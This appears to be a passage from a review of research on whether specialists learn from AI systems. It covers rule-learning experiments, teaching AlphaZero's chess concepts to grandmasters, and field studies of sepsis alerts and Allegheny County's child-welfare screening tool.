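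A doctor might pass this test without finding the model intelligible in Weld and Bansal's sense. She might learn from the intensive care model that a certain combination of breathing rate and blood oxygen is dangerous, and use this for years without being able to predict the model's output for any patient. But she cannot pass by copying the model's output, so the test is stricter than most of the experiments on decisions.

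### A rule that students could use but not find

Muggleton and colleagues ran the first experiment designed to meet Michie's ultra-strong standard, which requires a machine to teach people something they could not have learned from the data alone. They gave 43 cognitive science students, all trained in logic, a fictitious chemistry problem. The students saw which substances were linked and some test results showing which pairs were "exothermic". A pair was exothermic if one substance led to the other through a third, by either of two kinds of link. This hidden pattern had the same structure as "grandparent" in a family tree. A program called Metagol learned it from the examples and expressed it in four short rules.

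Twenty-two of the students first looked for the pattern themselves. Thirteen wrote down a rule, and only one got it right. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test. After seeing Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on a similar test. A second group of 21, who saw the rules without having searched for the pattern or taken the first test, averaged 4.33. The difference between 5.24 and 4.33 was not significant, so practice probably explains little of the improvement.

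The first score is oddly low. Five of the seven questions were true-or-false, and guessing on those alone would have earned 2.5 points on average. Many students presumably gave no answer when they had no rule to go on, so part of the gain may come from students being more willing to answer. Even so, 5.24 is well above what guessing would earn.

A bigger doubt is whether the students had to remember the rules. Muggleton and colleagues define comprehensibility by what people can do without looking at the rules again. But in another experiment in the same paper, the rules stayed on the page beside the questions, and the researchers do not report hiding them in this one. If the students could still see the rules, the experiment shows that people can apply a rule they would not have found, which is valuable but closer to using a reference card than to learning the rule.

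### Rules that helped and rules that harmed

Ai and colleagues removed the explanations before the final test, and found that a correct rule can make people perform worse. They disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players win by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. The two games have the same structure, but few people notice, so experience with noughts and crosses gives them little advantage.

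Online workers chose moves in 15 positions, practised, and then chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the same positions. During practice, everyone learned which moves were right. Half also saw explanations in words and pictures, based on rules a program had learned. The main analysis covers 58 people with middling scores at the start, 29 in each group.

The rules rely on the idea of a "pair", which is two of the three places needed to win, with the third still empty.

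| Position | What the rule tells the player to do | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the move that wins | None |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent with none | Better than practice alone (P = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make exactly one pair, so that once the opponent has blocked it you can make two | Scores fell (P = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain these results with their cognitive window, which requires a rule to be short enough to take in and easier to apply than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in one move fails the second condition because it only tells players to do what they would do anyway. The two-move rule meets both conditions because it is short and counting pairs is easier than imagining the opponent's replies.

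The three-move rule has seven clauses. Ai and colleagues estimated from people's written descriptions of their strategies that the online workers could handle about two clauses and a group of students about four. By their formula, a learner would have to search through about a thousand possible rules for two clauses, a million for four and 34 billion for seven. They suspect that people learned only part of the rule. Someone who remembers "make exactly one pair" and forgets the rest will often make the wrong pair, and might have done better by thinking the position through.

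The theory fits the results, but the experiment did not test it independently, because the limits came from participants in the same experiment. The size of the harm is also unclear. According to the paper's abstract, people with the explanation did worse than people who learned alone, but according to the results section, they did worse than they themselves had earlier. Three previous trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect, perhaps because many participants already played well. A trial of the Island Game with university students was too small to show anything, as one of its groups had only two people.

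Some people seem to have improved without being able to explain why. Online workers who had seen the explanations wrote 37 accounts of a two-move win, and only 2 described the strategy well. The researchers asked mainly about moves that had been wrong or slow, so the accounts make the participants look less articulate than they were. Still, a test that asked people to state the rule would have missed much of what they could do with it.

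A long rule may be teachable in parts. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people with no programming experience to sort objects by weight using a balance scale. The efficient method, merge sort, repeatedly combines short ordered sequences. People sorted better if they learned to combine two ordered sequences before they tried sorting than if they learned the tasks in the opposite order. Some rediscovered the strategy of dividing the problem into smaller ones. People who also saw explanations based on machine-learned rules adapted their methods and performed better. People might therefore be able to learn a rule that would overwhelm them in one sitting if they already know its components. Experienced specialists know many components that novices lack, so limits estimated from online workers may be too low for specialists.

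### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

The programs in these experiments stored their knowledge as rules, which researchers could translate into English, but a neural network's knowledge is spread over millions of numbers. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and is stronger than any human player. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that its network had learned to represent many concepts that human players use, although its training included no human games.

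Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. They treat a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, and find and select concepts as follows:

1. They collect positions in which two versions of AlphaZero prefer different moves. The stronger version is 75 rating points ahead, enough to score about 61 per cent against the other, so whatever separates them is something AlphaZero learned late in its training.
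2. For each position they take the continuation that AlphaZero judges best, along with some that it considered and judged worse.
3. They record the network's internal activity at every step of each continuation. In the layers they studied, this is a list of 16,384 numbers.
4. A program looks for a set of weights, v, that gives the best continuation a higher total than the worse ones at every step. It prefers weights that are mostly zero, so that the concept involves few of the numbers.
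5. Two filters remove concepts that another network cannot learn and concepts that already appear in human games.
6. For each remaining concept, the researchers find other positions in which the same weights separate the best continuation from worse ones. These become puzzles.

The condition in the fourth step is

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers at step t of the best continuation and z⁻ₜ the list at the same step of a worse one. Suppose a tiny network has only three numbers, which are (5, 3, 1) after AlphaZero's preferred move and (6, 1, 2) after a weaker one. The weights (0, 2, −1) give totals of 5 and 0, so they meet the condition. If they also do so at later steps, they may represent something that AlphaZero is trying to increase, though the weights alone give no hint of what it is. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers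 reverse the condition.

To test whether a concept is teachable, Schut and colleagues used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a pupil. They chose a version that agreed with the finished one on the best move in fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Pupils trained on the concept's positions improved much more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

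To test for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each direction from the patterns of activity that occur in grandmasters' games, and then from those in AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which eliminated 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of a thousand candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

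The novelty filter measures only what appears in games, so it may count an idea as new when grandmasters already know it but opponents rarely give them the chance to use it. The teachability test may not isolate the concept either, because pupils that studied a concept's positions also got better at random positions. The studied positions may simply have taught them to play better chess in general, and the grandmasters could have benefited in a similar way.

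### Four grandmasters

The four participants were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without any name or description of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts without help.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
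| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

(The preprint of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, puts the fourth grandmaster's final score at 44 per cent, which is 7 out of 16.)

All four players improved, the fourth by only one puzzle, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 before the lesson to 24 of 51 after it. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles across the three stages, but the scores count only the 12 to 16 before the lesson and the 12 to 15 after it.

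Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The standard error seems too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Whole-number changes in that pattern that average 0.85 have a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The gain could still be significant, but by a much smaller margin, and the 13 results come from only four people.

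The experiment also lacked a control group, such as other grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, as some of the pupil networks did. Without one, it is unclear whether the players learned the particular concepts or only that the answer to these puzzles tends to be a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think players at this level are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. The players also solved different puzzles before and after the lesson. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but with four puzzles per concept, an easier set after the lesson could produce an apparent gain.

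An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Since AlphaZero is the stronger player, matching it more often probably means playing better. But a position can have two good moves, and a grandmaster who chose the one AlphaZero didn't would have scored nothing.

One concept that a grandmaster seems to have learned involves a quiet move that prepares an unusual sacrifice. In one puzzle the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural move that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further, to g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn, and only then brings it back to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defence around Black's king, which justifies a detour that looks like a waste of time. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a poor trade by the usual count of nine points for six, and come out ahead. If the pawn had not advanced,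 the same sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle for this concept, a modest queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice on the side of the board where White's king stands. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards, and called the idea in the second puzzle useful but "not natural".

Five concepts brought no improvement. Schut and colleagues suggest that some puzzles were harder than others, some concepts may be harder to teach, and players may have overthought their answers. Each grandmaster studied a different set of concepts, so a failure could equally be due to the player rather than the concept. The players also could not try their own moves and see how AlphaZero would respond. Schut and colleagues suggest adding this, which is similar to the what-if questions Weld and Bansal wanted users to be able to ask.

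These results are the best evidence so far that leading specialists can learn from a network's internal knowledge, but they are a proof of concept. The task is also easier in chess than it would be in medicine, because AlphaZero's judgement is reliable and anyone can play a position out to see what happens. A concept taken from the pneumonia model could turn out to be the asthma pattern, and doctors who learned it would put patients at greater risk than doctors who didn't.

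### Knowledge without a name

Schut and colleagues taught with examples partly because they had no words for what they had found. They describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any label oversimplifies. They calculated how the concept involving quiet moves and sacrifices relates to concepts that already have names, and found links with gaining space and recapturing pieces. A player who heard only "space" and "recapture" would not find the bishop's detour. The researchers acknowledge that it is not obvious what the two puzzles have in common.

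Other networks may also depart from human concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. This drop in accuracy does not establish that the network has replaced human concepts with better ones that people could learn.

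In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining words that people and models would share. Some would stand for human concepts that a model needs to learn, and others for machine concepts that people need to learn. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied.

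Both of these words stand for things people already understand, so the demonstration covers only the first kind. For the second kind, researchers might find a pattern in chest X-rays that a network uses and radiologists have never noticed, name it, and show radiologists images in which it is strong or weak. They would then test whether the radiologists could recognise it in new images without the network.

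A name alone would probably not be enough. In their other experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students unnamed rules about family relationships and asked what each meant. Students who correctly named the rule for "ancestor" averaged 5.75 out of 7 on questions about it, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. But telling students to think of a name before they answered did not help, so naming a rule may be a sign of understanding it rather than the cause. Students also understood rules better when the rules used "mother" and "father" instead of arbitrary symbols. A newly coined word is an arbitrary symbol until people learn what it refers to, and they would still need the examples to learn that.

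Another approach is to translate a network's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed work on training language models to answer questions about their own internal activity. Specialists would find sentences easier to read than lists of numbers, but a translation into existing words may replace an unfamiliar concept with the nearest familiar one. If a translation said that an AlphaZero move gained "more space", a grandmaster reading it could not tell what it had left out.

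## Observation of systems in daily use

In most trials, specialists use an unfamiliar system on no more than a few dozen cases. A nurse or social worker who uses a system at work has months to see how it behaves, can ask colleagues about it, and is responsible for real patients or families. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that researchers need to study such people in their workplaces, because organisational pressure, lack of time and limited resources affect how they make decisions.

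### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch in 2018 to catch sepsis early in its emergency department. Every hour, a neural network estimates how likely each patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours. A nurse elsewhere in the hospital watches the results on a tablet, where each patient has a coloured card. Yellow, orange and red mean low, medium and high risk, and black means the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis. The card includes some clinical information, but no reasons for the rating. The nurse telephones the emergency doctor about every red or black card, and the doctor decides whether to treat the patient.

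*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how the sepsis system was developed. The developers did not try to explain its predictions because experts often disagree about who has sepsis, the recommended treatment is the same whatever the cause, and doctors already rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work. Instead, they had clinicians help choose the data and design the screen, and they trained nurses individually during their shifts. A one-page sheet, modelled on drug labels, listed what the model was for and where not to use it, such as in intensive care.

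An anthropologist with separate funding conducted 27 interviews and watched staff at work for more than 30 hours. Before calling a doctor, the nurses read the patient's record so that they could answer questions about the case, a step the designers had not planned. The doctors therefore heard the nurse's reasons for worrying about the patient, which may have had nothing to do with what produced the network's output. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs an explanation, though a model's output does not, and that connecting the output to the decision takes considerable work.

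The nurses' reading also acted as a filter. Only about 20 per cent of patients with a high-risk score later developed sepsis, so a doctor who treated every patient with a red card would have treated four unnecessarily for each one who needed it. An earlier warning system at the hospital had sent alerts straight to clinicians' screens, more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86 per cent of them.

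The doctors were less satisfied than the nurses. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors, starting four months after the launch. The nurses considered the system accurate. The doctors trusted it less, found the calls disruptive and pointed to patients it had missed. Some asked why a patient who did not look septic had a high score, and the nurses could not explain it. Nurses who were unsure about a warning sometimes waited for more information before calling. Such delays matter because patients who developed sepsis did so about two hours after admission on average.

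One doctor reported being able to bet on getting a call an hour after ordering blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood. The doctor had learned from experience, without any explanation, to answer the question of what would happen if he or she ordered them. If the doctor was right, the network treated the order as a sign of sepsis. But doctors order cultures because they already suspect an infection, so this doctor learned nothing new from the call. Being able to predict the network made its advice less valuable to the doctor, who had no way to correct the network.

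Both papers come from the team behind Sepsis Watch, and four of the 15 people Sandhu and colleagues interviewed had helped design it. Neither paper reports whether patients did better. The developers had registered a clinical trial to find out.

### TREWS

Another sepsis system, TREWS, did give reasons. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses who had used it for at least six months at a 285-bed hospital in the north-eastern United States. The alert appears in the patient's electronic record and opens a page that lists the measurements in the model, with stars beside the most important ones. To choose them, the program replaces each measurement with the average for all patients and calculates how much the predicted risk changes. Mrs Hale's breathing rate of 28 would get a star if replacing it with the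 average changed her predicted risk more than replacing most of her other measurements did. The star does not show how large the change was, or whether the measurement had raised or lowered her predicted risk.

Clinicians had little time to explore features such as the stars. None of them fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed that it checked each measurement against a fixed limit, as the hospital's previous alert had. The clinicians did not think knowing the system's reasoning about a particular patient would change their decision. They trusted TREWS because they had seen it work, because colleagues recommended it, or because they knew how the developers had tested it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled the doctor's own.

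The alert was also easy to check. At the clinicians' request, the developers had made the system wait for a sign of organ damage before alerting anyone, so doctors could go to the bedside and see that something was wrong. This fits Fok and Weld's view that advice helps when people can verify it easily, but waiting for that sign loses some of the early warning that a predictive system could provide.

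Clinicians certainly used TREWS. Henry and colleagues cite data from five hospitals in which clinicians recorded a judgement on 89 per cent of 31,591 alerts, compared with the 6 to 45 per cent that the paper gives as the usual response to such systems. The clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of the alerts they judged. Neither figure shows that they judged correctly, since doctors who agreed with every alert would have produced higher numbers. The interviews are also limited as evidence, because people may not know what influenced them and some of the researchers had developed the system.

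Clinicians at another hospital system were interviewed before it introduced a sepsis alert. According to *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, they wanted to be taught, before the alert went into use, how the developers had built the model and which factors it used. The TREWS users also valued this kind of information, and the only information they could do without was the explanation of individual alerts.

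### Radiologists who questioned the advice

Radiologists can check a tool's answer against the image it came from. In a field study published in 2022, Lebovitz and co-authors followed radiologists working with three diagnostic tools. The radiologists used the advice only where they had ways to question it and relate it to their own reading. *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these ways. When a tool disagreed with a radiologist about a CT scan, the radiologist examined the scan again. The tools gave no reasons, so the radiologists had to work out for themselves what might explain the disagreement.

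Looking again works better for some outputs than others. If a tool marks a spot on a lung, the radiologist knows where to look and can decide whether the spot matters. A single number for the whole image gives her much less to investigate. Looking again also takes time, and a radiologist who does it only after a disagreement will miss any mistake that she and the tool both make. The dermatologists in the eye-tracking experiment also looked harder when they disagreed.

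Rinta-Kahila and colleagues add that the radiologists learned from these checks and treated patients more accurately. An observer can support the claim about learning more easily than the claim about accuracy, which requires knowing what was actually wrong with the patients.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers a rare chance to see what specialists do when a system in daily use is wrong. Since August 2016, workers who answer Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses county records, such as those of earlier reports, criminal history and mental health treatment, to calculate a score from 1 to 20. At first, the score reflected the risk that the child would be reported again or removed from home within two years. Workers see the score but no reasons for it. If the risk of removal is high enough,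 they see a "mandatory" notice instead, and need a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

For more than a year, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incorrect information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Their data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

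The workers took the tool into account. Before it arrived, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have received a mandatory notice, and afterwards 71 per cent. But they did not follow it blindly, since among cases with the same displayed score, the likelihood of an investigation differed depending on whether the score was right.

| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Workers ordered an investigation | Investigated cases in which the family then received services |
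|---|---|---|
| Correct score was higher | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct score was the same or lower | About 30% | 15% |

The last column suggests that these were good decisions. Later research in the same office reported that the caseworkers who visit families and decide whether to offer services do not see the score, so it probably did not sway them directly.

The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases with a mandatory notice, and 57 per cent of those where the notice was a mistake. In cases with lower scores, an inflated score made no clear difference to how often they investigated.

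Workers may have overridden wrong scores without realising the tool was faulty. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which still contained the correct information. Most had also done the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell whether an explanation would have helped. If the screen had listed "earlier reports: 0" for a family that a worker knew well, she might have spotted the fault at once. But such a summary might have persuaded other workers that they no longer needed to open the records, and they would have missed the fault. The fault also did not affect cases at random, so the correctly and incorrectly scored cases may have differed in other ways.

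### Learning to predict the score

In 2021 Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues went to the office to see how the workers reached these decisions, and they reported what they saw in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). They spent about 37.5 hours with nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions.

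The county had published documents about the tool, but its designers told the workers little because they feared that workers would adjust the data to get the score they wanted. The workers experimented instead, betting with each other on the score and sometimes calculating it with and without one family member to see the difference. After years of this they could often predict the score, which is half of what Weld and Bansal mean by intelligibility.

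The workers did not fully understand how the tool scored reports. They believed that a report with more people in it always scored higher, but the model lowers the score slightly for each additional child. One screener told the researchers that the type of allegation made no difference, then saw the score rise after entering new allegations. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data. Such surprises made some workers distrust the tool, and one compared using it to "religious faith".

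The workers had more confidence in what they knew about a family than in the score. In one case, the score seemed to be high mainly because of the father's record, but he was in prison and had no contact with the child. In other cases, separated parents had repeatedly reported each other during a custody dispute, and each report could raise the score. A list of features leaves such facts out, as the Colorado screeners had found with Sibyl.

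Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use a framework that distinguishes the gap between the model and the user's understanding of it from the gap between the model and reality. Explaining a prediction can close the first gap. The case of the father in prison is an example of the second, and to close it the worker has to explain something to the developers.

Workers in Allegheny County had learned to predict the model fairly well but had almost no power to correct it. They could send comments about scores they thought were wrong, but they felt that the replies merely defended the tool, and some gave up.

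Workers also felt pressure to agree with the tool. Managers held monthly meetings about how often workers overrode the mandatory notices. Some workers admitted ordering investigations they considered unnecessary because, as one supervisor put it, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". A researcher who saw only the county's data would have mistaken these decisions for trust in the tool.

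Many Allegheny workers wanted to know which factors had produced a score, and one said she would pay more attention to the score if she knew. The Colorado screeners who tried Sibyl had shown almost no interest in how their model worked. This may be because they were trying out a tool that already listed the factors, whereas the Allegheny workers had spent years guessing at them. *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection* presents the Allegheny tool as a success of human-centred design, due partly to the agency's leadership, but the workers' own accounts are much less favourable.

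### Did the workers make fairer decisions?

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) combined findings from the same visits with county data to study how often workers ordered investigations of Black and white children. It compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every case with a score of 15 or more.

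| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| The tool alone (imaginary policy) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

The workers more than halved the difference that the tool alone would have produced, but nobody had proposed letting the tool decide alone. The difference was only about two points smaller than in the workers' own earlier decisions. The result also depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 15 is a natural choice because the tool labels such scores "high risk", but it gives nearly the largest difference of any cut-off from 10 to 20. GroupLens' blog post about the paper, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), takes its numbers from a separate extended analysis, so the figures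 may have changed since.

A smaller difference does not prove that the decisions were better for the children. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than the workers did. But the workers, like the screeners in Colorado, were deciding whether a child was safe now, which is a different question. Researchers therefore cannot settle who was right by comparing both with the outcomes the tool was trained to predict.

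Even basic estimates of the workers' behaviour depend on how researchers handle the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply that workers closed 34 per cent of the cases with a mandatory notice, while Cheng and colleagues put the figure at 21 per cent of children. The two studies covered different periods, and Cheng and colleagues used the corrected scores.

### Support before explanation

Some specialists never use a system enough to need an explanation. Simkute's doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (2024), reports ten in-depth interviews with scientists and AI developers at a life-science organisation. The organisation was collecting more data than its scientists could process by hand, yet few of them used the AI tools meant to help.

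The developers overestimated how much the scientists knew about computing. They expected the scientists to install the software and type commands on their own, and described the tools in technical terms without saying what the tools could do for a particular project. Scientists who got stuck at this stage became frustrated and turned against the tools. The scientists were willing to spend time on a tool when they could see how it would help their work.

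Simkute therefore argues that organisations should take four steps before they add explanations. Developers and scientists should design the training together, scientists should have help when they first use a system, developers should make clear what the system can do, and both groups should agree on how they will work together. Duke's hospital had done most of this for its nurses. Simkute did not test whether the four steps increase the use of AI, and a study of ten people at one organisation cannot show how common these problems are. But the thesis identifies a reason for failure that would not show up in an experiment, where the experimenter always installs the software and gives the instructions.

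### Conflicts with the laboratory

The field studies agree with the experiments in one respect. The stars in TREWS seem to have had little effect on clinicians' decisions, much as saliency maps and feature lists in controlled trials usually added little benefit beyond the prediction itself.

The findings conflict on how people respond to advice without an explanation. Psychiatrists in the antidepressant trial largely ignored such advice when it was right and did worse when it was wrong. Nurses at Duke acted on unexplained warnings every day, and workers in Allegheny County resisted many wrong scores. Experience may explain part of the difference, since the psychiatrists had never seen their system before and had no colleagues who could vouch for it.

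Specialists at work also often have information that the model lacks. A hotline worker has heard the caller's voice, and a doctor can examine the patient. Kawakami and colleagues point out that in much of the earlier research, the AI had all the relevant information that the person had, and sometimes more. Experiments that leave out the specialist's extra information remove their best protection against a wrong prediction, so they may underestimate how well people manage with an opaque system. They may also exaggerate how much people need an explanation, because the participants have no other way to judge the prediction.

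Whether people make their own judgment before seeing the model's output may also matter. In the apartment-price experiment, seeing the model's weights did not harm people who had made their own estimate first. Cheng and colleagues describe the hotline workers as making a recommendation before they run the tool, which would give them similar protection. But Kawakami and colleagues, who studied the same office, describe them as using the score to make the recommendation. Practice may have varied among workers.

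Observation cannot show which of these differences is responsible, because the sites differed in many ways at once. Duke had specially trained nurses watch the screen. The TREWS developers attended staff meetings and changed the system when clinicians complained. Allegheny County told its workers little about its system and monitored how often they disagreed with it. The stakes also differed, since a false alarm at Duke usually led to a telephone call, while one in Allegheny County could lead to an investigator visiting a family's home.

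The sites are also unlikely to be typical. Researchers can easily miss systems that staff quickly abandoned, because there are no current users to interview. Sepsis Watch, TREWS and the Allegheny tool all give users a score, a colour or an alert, and specialists may behave differently with a language model that explains its answers in fluent prose.

A hospital could isolate the effect of explanations by adding them to an existing system in randomly chosen wards and leaving the other wards as they were. Staff in both groups would have the same training, patients' records and months of experience. The hospital would have to compare patients' outcomes as well as how often clinicians agreed with the alerts. For a condition as hard to define as sepsis, it would first have to decide which alerts had been right.
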